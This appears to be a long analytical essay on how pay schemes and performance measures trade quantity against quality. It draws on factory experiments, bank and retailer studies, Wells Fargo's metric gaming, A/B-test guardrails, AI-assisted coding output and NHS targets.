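| Piece rate | Baseline | | 0.132% |
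| Piece rate | Letter only | +1% | 0.123% |
| Piece rate | Bonus | +5% | 0.125% |

In the published version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. They suspect that piece-rate workers were already working about as fast as they could, so a bonus would speed them up little and give them little reason to cut corners.

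That is plausible, but the factories, not the researchers, chose the base pay, and the jobs also differed. All the flat-wage workers did packing and finishing, while all the piece-rate workers wedged parts into clock modules or twined metal thread for them. Even before the bonus, the defect rate in the piece-rate jobs was about a fourteenth of that in the flat-wage jobs, so perhaps the piece-rate jobs are easier to do correctly.

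The factories may also have gained from the bonus despite the extra defects. Suppose a flat-wage worker makes 100 units on the day of the letter and 129 on the day of the bonus. If each unit can have only one mistake, the average defect rates imply about 2.4 mistakes on the first day and 4.1 on the second. The firm gets 29 more units and 1.7 more mistakes, so before counting the cost of the bonus, it loses only if a mistake costs more than 17 times what a unit is worth. If each unit can have up to five mistakes, the figure is about 3.4 times. A mistake that stops an alarm from working might well cost that much, but a badly folded instruction sheet hardly would. Where mistakes cost little, measuring quality could cost more than the damage it prevents.

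### Where quality held up without a reward

Hong and colleagues found a clearer loss of quality than most of the earlier studies they review. They think this is because employers in those studies could usually observe quality, even if they didn't pay for it. Hossain and List (2012), for example, found no loss of quality when they offered a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, for jobs where managers could observe quality.

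Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The reports came in faster, and the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who can't pay for every dimension of a job should at least try to observe the unpaid ones, and perhaps publicise the results. This would be a cheap counterbalancing measure. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these studies randomized whose quality was visible. The two factory studies used different jobs, and a referee has other reasons to write less to an author than to an editor. A direct test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of the workers that inspectors can trace every unit to the person who made it.

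It can also be hard to tell whether quality fell at all. In a study by Englmaier, Roider and Sunde, an employer made a piece rate more conspicuous to its workers. Hong and colleagues cite a 2014 version and describe the effect on quality as insignificant. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, cite what seems to be a 2016 version of the same study, on harvesting teams, and say that quality suffered.

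### What a pay scheme tells workers about monitoring

A quantity bonus can coincide with better quality. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why the evidence is so mixed on whether workers paid for quantity neglect quality. According to Hong and colleagues, a 2012 version of the study found that workers on a piece rate produced higher-quality work than workers on a flat wage, the opposite of what the standard multitask model predicts.

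Their explanation is that workers can infer something about how well an employer monitors them from the pay scheme it chooses. A new worker may not know whether anyone will check her work, but she knows that an employer that can't check quality would be unwise to offer a piece rate, because it would pay for a lot of shoddy goods. So when an employer offers one, she infers that it probably does check, and she takes care.

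This may also explain why the workers in Fujian behaved differently. They were regular employees who knew how lightly their factories inspected these jobs, and most had seen similar bonuses in busy seasons, so they probably learned nothing about inspection from the new one. If so, announcing a quality measure may improve recruits' work more than that of experienced staff, and the benefit may fade as recruits discover that nobody acts on the results.

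Workers' beliefs about whether the employer is looking matter here, not their beliefs about what good work is. None of these experiments tested whether workers had come to mistake the unit count for good work, so better quality is not evidence of less surrogation.

Monitoring may also affect which task people do first, the subject of *Missing the forest for the trees*, a laboratory study of how monitoring quantitative measures can distort people's priorities. The order matters most when people run out of time. A support worker who first clears the tickets her manager counts, and leaves help pages for the end of the day, will write none on busy days, even if she values both tasks equally. The study cites several papers on working from home, where a manager who can't see her staff may have little except the figures to judge them by.

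A field experiment by Barankay (2012), summarised by Manthei and Sliwka, shows that feedback can shift effort from one task to another. Furniture salespeople sold products from several firms. When one firm stopped telling them how they ranked, its sales rose. While they were receiving rankings, the salespeople had paid less attention to products on which they ranked poorly.

This is hard to explain with a model in which people respond only to pay. It also suggests a risk in adding measures for information only, because someone who keeps seeing a poor score on a counterbalancing measure may prefer to spend her time on work where she scores well.

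### Paying for quality as well

The most direct test of a counterbalancing measure is to pay for both quantity and quality and vary the pay for quality. *Loss aversion and the quantity–quality tradeoff* (Rubin, Samek and Sheremeta, 2017) reports an experiment that did this with a real task. When quality paid more, participants shifted their attention from quantity to quality, as the multitask model predicts. A firm that adds pay for quality should therefore expect slower work, and a fall in output does not necessarily mean that the scheme has failed.

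When pay for quality was low, loss-averse participants, who mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining the same sum, shifted further from quality to quantity than the others did. Rubin and colleagues suggest tailoring contracts to individuals, but an employer would first have to find out who is loss-averse, and employees who knew that their answers affected their contracts would have a reason to answer inaccurately.

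Fryer and Holden (2012) paid students for doing well academically and found a similar difference between people. According to Hong and colleagues, the payments had harmful side effects on low-achieving students but not on high-achieving ones. A counterbalancing measure that seems strong enough on average can therefore be too weak for some groups.

The size of the penalty needed to deter faulty work depends on how often someone checks. Suppose a worker gets the Fujian bonus of 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700 an hour. If she works carefully, she makes 720 good units. If she hurries, she makes 800, but one in every hundred is faulty. Hurrying earns her 80 × 0.2 = 16 yuan more an hour and produces 8 faulty units. To deter her from hurrying, the firm must deduct more than 2 yuan for each faulty unit, which is ten times the bonus for an extra unit.

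That calculation assumes that inspectors check every unit. If they check 5% of units, they will find only 0.4 faulty units an hour on average, and the deduction for each one has to exceed 40 yuan. In one of the Fujian sessions, a worker of average speed earned 60–65 yuan in base pay for the day. Few firms would take away most of a day's pay for one faulty clock part. The firm would do better to check more units or pay a smaller bonus for speed.

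In some jobs, the quality check is almost automatic. Hong and colleagues mention Lazear's (2000) study of workers who earned a piece rate for fitting car windscreens and had to replace faulty ones at their own cost. This combination of piece rate and penalty is unusually strong because customers have good reason to report a bad windscreen, and the firm evidently knew who had fitted it. The Fujian factories would have had to start recording who made what before they could do the same.

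### Better figures for a bank's managers

Manthei and Sliwka studied a German retail bank with more than 250 branches, where employees sold loans, investment products, savings plans and credit cards. If a branch met its profit target, the bank paid a bonus pool, which the branch manager divided among the staff. The average bonus was about 3.5% of an employee's salary for the quarter. Managers had no systematic data on individual sales, so they relied mainly on their own impressions.

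In 2003, the bank sorted its branches by size, profitability and growth and randomly picked 23 for a trial. Managers in these branches received figures for the profit each employee had brought in. The bank told the managers to set individual targets and divide the pool accordingly, and employees could see their own targets and results. The other branches carried on as before.

Manthei and Sliwka explain what might go wrong without such figures by modelling a manager who has limited time to watch her staff. Suppose a unit of loan sales is worth twice as much to the bank as a unit of card sales. For either product, an hour spent watching an employee sell gives the manager an estimate whose random error is as large as the random variation in the employee's actual results. To judge total profit accurately, she should spend more of her time on loans, because mistakes about loans matter more. Because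 she knows her impressions are unreliable, she also keeps her ratings close to what she expected beforehand, so an employee who sells more than expected gets only part of the credit.

Their formulas give these results for the example:

| What the manager has | Time spent on loans | Time spent on cards | Credit for extra loan sales | Credit for extra card sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours per employee | 1 h 40 min | 20 min | 63% | 25% |
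| One hour per employee | 1 h | none | 50% | 0% |
| Exact sales figures | none needed | none needed | 100% | 100% |

A manager with twice as many staff has half as much time for each. Her best choice is then to ignore card sales completely, even though cards make money, and her staff will learn that selling them does nothing for their bonus. In the clothing-company experiments, evaluators seemed to skip unfamiliar measures because those measures were hard to interpret. In this model, by contrast, a manager neglects part of the job even though she uses her time as well as she can.

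The model predicts that exact figures help most in large branches and with less important products, and the results broadly agree. Profits rose, mainly because of larger branches, where they increased by more than 5%. Sales also rose for products that had made up a smaller share of the total.

In small branches, by contrast, sales of the bank's core products fell significantly, while sales of its minor ones rose. Most employees there sold everything, so time spent on one product left less for the others. Since the larger branches drove the increase in profits, small branches seem to have gained sales of some products largely by losing sales of others. Better figures thus helped most where managers had many people to watch and staff could specialise.

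The trial can't confirm that managers' limited attention was the reason. The treated branches got figures, individual targets and a closer link between sales and bonuses all at once, and any of these could have raised profits. Manthei and Sliwka also point out that people may work harder just because others can see their results. The groups were also not perfectly matched. In the first three months of the year, the treated branches averaged 207 customer appointments a month and the others 249, although they had about the same number of staff.

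The bank also measured every product by its profit, so a manager could add up the figures without choosing weights. Most firms with a quality problem lack this advantage. But profit in the year of the sale is a poor measure of whether a customer needed the loan.

### Gaming before the figures counted

After the bank announced that it would track individual sales, employees in the treated branches arranged more customer appointments, but profits did not rise significantly until the tracking began. Manthei and Sliwka infer that staff had contacted customers early and held back sales until those sales would count towards their own results.

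Suppose a branch normally makes 100 in profit each month, and its staff delay sales that would earn 5 in profit from the last month before a new measure starts to the first month after. Profit rises from 95 to 105, an increase of more than 10%, although the branch has sold nothing extra. Over six months, the same delay adds less than 1% to average monthly profit. A company that tries out the measure for only a month could mistake a change in timing for harder work.

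Delaying a sale takes little ingenuity, and staff could do it as soon as they heard about the plan. Other kinds of gaming take longer to discover. The workers in Fujian worked under the bonus for about a day and probably didn't expect it to be offered again, so they had little reason to look for anything cleverer than hurrying. They also couldn't game the quality inspections, because they didn't know about them.

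Once pay depends on an inspection, workers have reason to learn what the inspectors look for, when they come and which faults they miss. Rubin and colleagues showed that people respond to pay for quality within an experiment, but did not show what workers would learn from a year of the same inspections. Workers may also get better at careful work with practice, so a short trial could exaggerate how much the quality measure reduces output.

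## Scorecards and counterbalancing measures inside companies

Companies keep scorecards for years, so their records can show what staff do once they are used to a measure. But companies choose where and when to adopt a scorecard, so an improvement may come from whatever led them to adopt it rather than from the scorecard itself.

Comparing units within one firm reduces this problem. Davis and Albright (2004), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Balanced Scorecard Implementation on Financial Performance*, found that bank branches using a balanced scorecard had better financial results than branches of the same bank that did not use one. The study covered only nine branches, and they were not randomly assigned, so one or two unusually good managers could account for the difference.

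### Seventeen measures at a plumbing supplier

Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a distributor of heating and plumbing products that had paid branch staff a bonus based on branch profit. Senior managers worried that this led branches to schedule investments to suit their bonuses, compete with each other for customers and neglect customer loyalty. In August 2002, one British division replaced the profit bonus with a scorecard of 17 measures, including sales growth, customer retention and staff turnover. Another division kept the old bonus.

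Each month, a branch earned 3 points for every measure rated green, 1.5 for amber and none for red. Each branch worker received £1 per point, up to a maximum of £51 a month, or about 5% of her salary. The scheme cost about as much as the old bonus, so any effect came from its design and not from extra money.

Griffith and Neely matched each of the 156 scorecard branches with the nearest branch of the other division, which was 4.5 kilometres away on average. Builders typically bought from both divisions, so local booms and slumps should have affected both branches in a pair. Griffith and Neely estimated how the gap between the two branches changed, allowing for weather and national demand.

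| Monthly change relative to the other division | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +£8,305 | +£8,903 |
| Gross profit (before branch costs) | +£1,512 | +£2,565 |
| Transport costs | +£704 | +£1,014 |
| Labour costs | +£192 | +£675 |
| Trading profit (after branch costs) | +£771 | +£995 |

The average branch sold £152,500 of goods a month, so the increase in sales was 5–6%. Costs also rose, and neither change in trading profit was statistically significant. Griffith and Neely conclude that profits did not increase, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish that. A rough 95% confidence interval for the second year runs from a fall in profit of £660 a month to a rise of £2,650, or −4% to +17% of average trading profit.

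The gains were concentrated in branches whose managers had more than ten years' experience. In those branches, what seems to be monthly trading profit rose by £1,854 in the first year and £2,218 in the second, compared with £206 and £70 under less experienced managers. The published version, *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2009), also reports that experience mattered. But the difference between the groups is uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the second-year difference runs from about −£200 to £4,500.

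Interviews with 20 managers suggest how experience could help. The scorecard showed a manager how many customers she had lost but not which ones or why. One experienced manager relied on counter staff who had worked with him for years and noticed when a regular stopped coming in. Another manager described looking for the red and amber measures he "could influence easily" and leaving the rest. Since every measure paid the same, his approach made sense for the bonus, whether or not those measures mattered most to the branch. Ridgway described this problem of having several measures without guidance on how to trade them off in 1956.

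Selection could explain some of the results. The managing director of the scorecard division was keener on new management methods and may have made other changes at the same time. The division's trading profits had also been falling relative to the other division's before 2002. The fall stopped when the scorecard was introduced, which could mean that the scorecard helped more than the averages show, or that the division would have recovered anyway. The sales estimate also depends on the baseline, dropping to £4,538 a month if the comparison period includes the year after the firm suspended the scheme.

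Even a perfect comparison could not isolate the effect of the number of measures, because the firm also gave managers more information and took away their discretion over how to share the bonus. Griffith and Neely think the information mattered more than the incentive, because experienced managers had no obvious reason to care more about the bonus than less experienced ones but could make better use of the figures.

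### Values as a guide to trade-offs

Experienced managers could judge for themselves which measure to work on next. A company can also try to give everyone a common basis for that judgement. Breda Sweeney, Patricia Martyn and Anne Lillis studied two medical-device companies whose managers had to meet competing targets for cost, quality and service. In FM magazine, Sweeney and Martyn describe how the managers used shared values to choose between these targets.

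The first company organised its work around patients. Town hall meetings and project reviews opened with the mission, and staff watched videos of patients who had received the company's products. Managers talked about a defect as a danger to someone already ill, a late delivery as an empty hospital shelf, and a cost saving as a way to reach people who could not yet afford the product. When managers had to choose between paying overtime and delivering late, they asked which option suited the mission, and this led them to favour paying overtime.

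At the second company, managers found the corporate values generic and changeable. Local leaders instead stressed the survival of the site. If quality or service slipped, or costs rose, the parent company might move production to a cheaper country, and the town would lose jobs. The goal of survival also helped managers weigh their targets, but it is a riskier guide than patient care. A manager who wants to protect the site has a reason to make its figures look good to head office, whatever happens to patients. Sweeney and Martyn warn that local values need to be carefully aligned with the corporate mission.

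They suggest simple rules such as "quality first, then service, then cost". Such a rule settles arguments quickly, but nobody could follow it literally, because the smallest improvement in quality would justify any expense. Managers still need to know when quality is good enough. The cases come from interviews, so they show how managers reasoned but not whether patients did better.

Targets can also override a company's written values. Wells Fargo, an American bank, had a "Vision & Values" statement, and its directors later found that the bank's sales goals increasingly conflicted with it.

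### How Wells Fargo's staff faked a quality check

Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Branch sales goals rose most years, and senior managers expected only about half the regions to meet them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) settled the American regulator's case against Wells Fargo. According to the order, thousands of employees had opened accounts, applied for cards or moved money without customers' consent to meet sales goals and earn bonuses. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people for such practices since 2011. Its own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. The bureau fined it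 $100 million, and two other authorities imposed a further $85 million between them.

Wells Fargo had other measures besides the sales target that people usually blame for its unwanted accounts. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from an outside law firm, describes a quality check called the Rolling Funding Rate. This was the share of new current and savings accounts into which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. It was a counterbalancing measure because customers will probably leave unwanted accounts empty, so the rate should fall when staff push such accounts. The bank began tracking funding after a rise in sales violations in 2002, and in 2010 it told district managers that their bonuses could shrink if the rate fell below 85%.

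Staff found two ways around the check. The first was to stay just above the minimum. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above 87.5% and reminded the manager of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". At 87.5%, one new account in eight can stay empty, so a limit meant to discourage unwanted accounts was being used to allow some of them.

The second was "simulated funding". An employee opened an account without the customer's knowledge, then moved money into it from the customer's existing account or briefly deposited her own money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that employees did this because the bank's incentives rewarded new accounts only if they were funded soon after opening. In one case, a new account needed $100 in funding for the sale to count.

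Suppose a branch opens 100 accounts and customers fund 75 of them. It could reach 85% honestly by not opening 12 of the unwanted accounts, leaving 75 funded out of 88, but its sales would fall by 12. If staff instead move $100 into ten of the empty accounts, the branch reaches 85% and keeps all 100 sales. The quality check therefore gave staff who were already opening unauthorised accounts a reason to take customers' money as well.

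Staff gamed the customer survey too. Some entered false phone numbers or replaced a customer's email address with their own, so that the bank could not reach people who might give a poor score. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 phone numbers. The funding rate recorded deposits and the survey recorded opinions, but both relied on records that branch employees could change, so they were not independent checks.

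### A warning that managers had

Although staff gamed the funding rate, it still fell, from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2008 on, it was also below average every January, when the bank ran a sales campaign with higher daily targets. Senior managers therefore had a warning, but they treated low-quality accounts as a by-product of selling and worried that stricter standards would also reduce the number of accounts that customers used.

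The funding rate was less useful for finding where unauthorised accounts were a problem. After 2009, the Los Angeles region had a better funding rate than the bank as a whole, yet from 2011 to 2015 it had the most suspected simulated-funding accounts per employee of any region. Consultants found the same trend after removing the suspect accounts from the data.

Formal weights were also a poor guide to what mattered at work. Sales made up only a third of the requirements for a district manager's bonus, alongside customer experience and a measure of profit. But daily reports ranked managers on sales, and some managers called their branches several times a day to ask for the latest figures. Employees who admitted misconduct blamed this pressure much more often than the bonus. The retail bank that Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied had a similar gap between its scorecard and what superiors rewarded.

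Harris and Tayler consider Wells Fargo an extreme case of surrogation. They argue that the bank never had a cross-selling strategy, only a cross-selling metric that stood for long-term relationships. Some managers may have confused the two, but an employee who secretly moves a customer's money knows she is not building a relationship. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, also knew the difference. In 2004 she wrote that looking at one metric alone would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell", and she recommended balancing several measures.

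The chief executive's mistake looks more like surrogation. Wells Fargo's directors found that he relied on good survey results and was too slow to question the sales model. When he learned that the bank dismissed about 1% of branch staff each year for sales violations, he took this as proof that nearly everyone behaved well, although the figure counted only the people the bank had caught.

### A dozen measures and no sales goals

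In September 2016, Wells Fargo announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches. In January 2017, it introduced a new bonus plan based on customer service. The bank also replaced the managers responsible and centralised its controls. According to Harris and Tayler, it also began to judge its strategy by at least a dozen customer measures.

Nobody can tell from this case whether the dozen measures helped, because the bank removed the main reason to cheat at the same time. The timing also suggests that other changes mattered more. The funding rate began to recover in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its sales goals and put more effort into investigating misconduct, and it passed 95% by 2016. Suspected simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 until the data end in July 2015. Most of the improvement on these figures came before the bank dropped its goals. Dodd Frank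 Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) reports that another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ended its own order against the bank that year, but that doesn't show which reform worked.

A better quality check would have used something that branch staff could not easily produce themselves. The regulator's order pointed to one possibility, which was whether customers used their new accounts. In it, the regulator asked an independent consultant to examine whether the bank had adequate policies for closing new accounts, without a fee, if the customer did not use them during a grace period. Card payments in shops or regular wage deposits are much harder for a banker to fake than one deposit of $100.

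### Guardrails in online experiments

Internet companies use counterbalancing measures under more favourable conditions. They test a change to a website by showing it to a random group of users and comparing that group's behaviour with everyone else's. The company hopes the change will improve some measure, such as sales, but also limits how much it may worsen others, called guardrail metrics, such as page speed. A change that slows the page beyond the limit fails, even if it greatly increases sales. The team behind a change usually can't invent visitors or bookings the way bankers could invent deposits.

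According to CRO Learning Hub's *Metric Selection, Guardrail Metrics & OEC*, an anonymous guide, the home-rental company Airbnb has guardrails for revenue, bookings, page speed and the share of visitors who leave quickly. They flag about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb pauses about five. If those figures are right, most flagged experiments continue, so the guardrails mainly trigger reviews. A pause shows only that someone thought harm was likely, though the guide treats the paused experiments as ones that would have caused real harm. The count also leaves out any harmful changes that passed.

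How many pass depends on what the company does when it is unsure. It can block a change only if the data show harm, or it can approve a change only if the data show that any harm is within the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% fall in bookings, and the experiment measures the effect with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Using the usual 5% error rate, the two rules give these results:

| True effect on bookings | Users in the experiment | Blocked if the data must show harm | Blocked if the data must show safety |
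|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard number | 5% | 74% |
| 1.5% fall | Standard number | 44% | 98% |
| None | 16 times as many | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5% fall | 16 times as many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With the standard number of users, the first rule lets through more than half of the harmful changes, and the second blocks three-quarters of the harmless ones. A guardrail on a small experiment therefore either misses many harmful changes or blocks many harmless ones. According to the guide, the music service Spotify recommends starting with the first rule and moving to the second as a team gains experience.

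Adding guardrails makes chance failures more likely, as with any set of pass marks. With 20 independent guardrails under the first rule, 64% of harmless changes will fail at least one. Small permitted losses also add up, so if each change may slow the site by 0.5%, 20 approved changes can slow it by about 10%. Arizona's branches used their allowance of empty accounts in much the same way.

Some companies put a price on the harm instead. According to CRO Learning Hub, Amazon judged promotional emails by their revenue minus the future revenue lost when people unsubscribed. If an email earns $5,000 but causes 300 people to unsubscribe, and each would have brought in $20, the email loses $1,000. Unlike a pass mark, this gives teams a reason to reduce unsubscriptions even when they are already low. The result depends heavily on the $20 estimate, though. At $15, the same email would gain $500.

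### Twice the code at the same error rate

AI-assisted programming has made it easy to produce more code, so companies want to know whether quality has suffered. He and co-authors (2026) followed 802 developers whose pull requests, or proposed code changes, reached 2.09 times their baseline. Colleagues normally review pull requests before merging them into the main code. The share they merged stayed flat, and so did the share later undone.

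The flat rate suggests that the developers' extra output was not obviously broken code, because reviewers should then have rejected or later reverted a larger share of it. But at the same rate, twice as many changes still means twice as many failures. If 3% of changes get reverted, a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 209 goes from 3 reversions to about 6. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how valuable the extra changes are and how much harm each failure does, as it did with the clock-factory workers in Fujian.

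The number of pull requests may also be a poor measure of work. If changes have become smaller, a steady revert rate can hide a decline in quality. Suppose a developer used to submit 100 changes a month, of which 4 had to be reverted, and now splits each into two. If the code is no worse, 4 of 200 will be reverted, and the rate will halve to 2%. If the rate stays at 4%, 8 will be reverted for the same amount of work.

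The merge rate is also a weak measure because it depends on the reviewers. When twice as many changes arrive, reviewers have half as much time for each one unless the company adds reviewers or automates some of the work. They may keep approving the same share only because they look less closely. Reverts are a better check, since a serious fault will show up whatever the reviewer thought. But they miss features that nobody wanted and code that works today but makes the program harder to maintain.

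A measure of whether people want the software has to come from outside the development team. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. In their sample, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The extra pull requests in the study by He and co-authors may still have been valuable. The two studies looked at different developers and outputs, and many programs written inside companies never have a download count. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. More releases may compete for the same users, and a release that fixes a security flaw can be useful without attracting anyone new. Each study still supports caution about its own measures, because a jump in coding activity may not bring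 users much more software, and stable merge and revert rates do not establish that users benefited.

### Choosing measures that are safe to game

LeadDev's *Is Microsoft’s EngThrive framework immune to Goodhart’s Law?* (2026) describes EngThrive, a set of measures of developer productivity that Brian Houck led work on at Microsoft. EngThrive covers speed, ease and quality, and uses developers' wellbeing as a guardrail. Its designers tried to choose measures that do some good even when people game them. For example, Houck is happy for developers to split their pull requests, because small ones are easier to review and test.

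Microsoft tried this with a measure of how long new employees take to complete their first pull request. Managers overseeing about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first task, such as fixing a typo in a comment. The task had to be part of the team's real work, so new hires still had to set up their tools and learn how colleagues reviewed code. New hires completed their first pull request about 30% faster, and over the following year they completed 23% more pull requests than a control group.

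Houck takes this as evidence that gaming the measure led to good results. The design is clever because the shortcut required most of the useful preparation. But the evidence of long-term benefit is another count of pull requests, which Houck himself says people can raise by splitting their work. New hires whose first pull request was one line long might have learned to submit smaller ones. The trial would be more convincing if it also showed that the new hires delivered more working features, or that their teams had fewer faults to repair.

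EngThrive's other measures could reveal some of the downsides of speed. EngThrive counts "bad developer days", which people lose to interruptions, failed builds, incidents and compliance work. By this count, 52% of developer days at Microsoft were bad, and developers with at least three bad days a week were three times as likely to quit. Manheim told LeadDev the choice of measures impressed him. He still thinks people can game any group of metrics, and he advises companies to use them as a dashboard and keep them out of pay decisions.

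Microsoft does not use EngThrive to judge individual developers, which removes one strong reason to game it. Houck says the aim is instead to hold engineering leaders accountable. The pressure to game it could return if leaders' careers come to depend on the figures, since they decide what their teams work on and how. At Wells Fargo, managers measured on regional and district results passed their targets down to the branches.

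## Public targets and published rankings

When a government sets a target, hundreds of organisations face the same measure at once, and researchers can sometimes compare them with similar organisations that had no target. Public records also tend to cover enough years for staff to learn how to game a measure and for officials to replace it.

### Fifty measures in one star rating

From 2001 to 2005, National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services, received yearly ratings of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood describe the ratings in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) and examine them more closely in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Each rating combined about 50 measures, including a few key targets and a wider group that the government called a balanced scorecard. Managers of trusts that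 did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached only 40% in that time, but by early 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%.

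Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had falsely "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response time increases. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it, as expected if people were altering times to meet the target.

Trusts also had some control over which calls counted. Individual trusts classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. A trust could therefore improve its percentage without getting ambulances to patients any faster. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. That is effort diversion, because townspeople got a faster service while rural patients waited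 longer.

Hospitals found other ways to meet their A&E targets. Some drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. The star ratings did include a measure that this practice might worsen, ambulance response time, but a counterbalancing measure does little to restrain hospitals when it counts against the ambulance trust instead.

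Some of the worst harm fell outside all 50 measures. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

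Patient surveys provide a rough measure of A&E waits that is separate from the official target. Officially, 96% of patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but this should affect both surveys about equally. So waits probably got shorter, though not as short as the official figures suggest.

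Nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings, so Bevan and Hood cannot estimate how much of the improvement was real. They recommend regular audits, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure.

### England compared with Scotland

Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, used this difference to estimate the effect of targets for elective (non-emergency) hospital treatment. The maximum wait under England's targets was 18 months in March 2001 and fell by three months a year. The estimates below, from their 2008 working paper, give the change in England after the policy began minus the change in Scotland.

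| Outcome | Estimated effect of the English regime |
|---|---|
| Average wait of treated patients | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that 10% of treated patients exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Elective admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart-attack emergencies | 2.1 percentage points lower |

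Hospitals therefore did not shorten waits by treating fewer people, and the researchers found no sign that they neglected emergency patients or sent elective patients home sooner. The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to waiting-time targets, because much else could have changed in either country. It is safer to conclude only that there is no evidence that deaths rose.

To check that the targets were responsible, Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with each other. They measured the pressure on each hospital as the share of its waiting list that would breach the target unless treated that quarter. When this share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%. But hospitals also suspended about 2% more patients from the list and removed nearly 3% more, and neither group counted towards the target.

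In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), the same team reports that the comparison with Scotland depends partly on whether researchers use published or unpublished data, but that the share of people with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland with either source.

### Why both accounts can be right

Propper and colleagues conclude that the targets worked without clear harm elsewhere, while Bevan and Hood describe falsified records and patients who lost their sight. The accounts differ partly because Propper and colleagues studied elective admissions, whereas Bevan and Hood's strongest evidence of gaming comes from ambulance services, A&E departments and outpatient clinics.

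The data on waits also differ. Propper and colleagues used records in which a wait ran from the decision to admit a patient until the day she entered hospital. If a hospital suspended her from the waiting list for two months to meet its target, her recorded wait should still have included those two months once it treated her. Suspensions are therefore unlikely to explain the fall in waits. However, the records would omit patients whom hospitals removed from the list and never treated.

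Gaming can also be fairly common without cancelling an average improvement. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed a target. If a third of trusts under-report some response times by a minute and all trusts also get faster, the reported and actual averages both improve.

Finally, even a perfect analysis of national death rates would miss nonfatal harm, such as the harm to the 25 eye patients. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are crude and cover only patients whom hospitals treated.

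Neither account shows that using 50 measures helped. England had the key targets, the wider scorecard, published ratings and a credible threat of dismissal, while Scotland did not have this combination. The other measures may have protected emergency care, or doctors may have kept treating emergencies as they always had.

### Paying family doctors by indicator

In April 2004, the NHS introduced a much larger set of measures, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, for family doctors across the United Kingdom. It began with more than 150 indicators, which determined 20–25% of a practice's income. Practices earned points on each indicator, such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure was under control. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*, a point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second.

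Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) compared indicators that earned points with indicators that never did. If the rewards diverted effort, care that earned nothing should have suffered. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, combined those results with later studies. For each indicator, they estimated how far recorded quality was above or below its earlier trend.

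| Type of indicator | Median change after one year | Median change after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 points | −1.9 points |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 points | −12.8 points |

The changes are in percentage points. Rewarded care improved faster than expected in the first year, but after three years it was barely better than its earlier trend. Unrewarded care did not suffer at first but later fell slightly behind its trend. It may have kept improving, but more slowly.

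The shortfall was concentrated in simple tasks such as taking measurements, where the median was 4.3 points below trend after three years. For unrewarded treatments, it was 0.2 points below. This is modest evidence of effort diversion, and it comes from just 19 indicators. Other studies in the review found the opposite effect. When practices were rewarded for doing a task for one group of patients, they also did it better for groups that earned them no reward.

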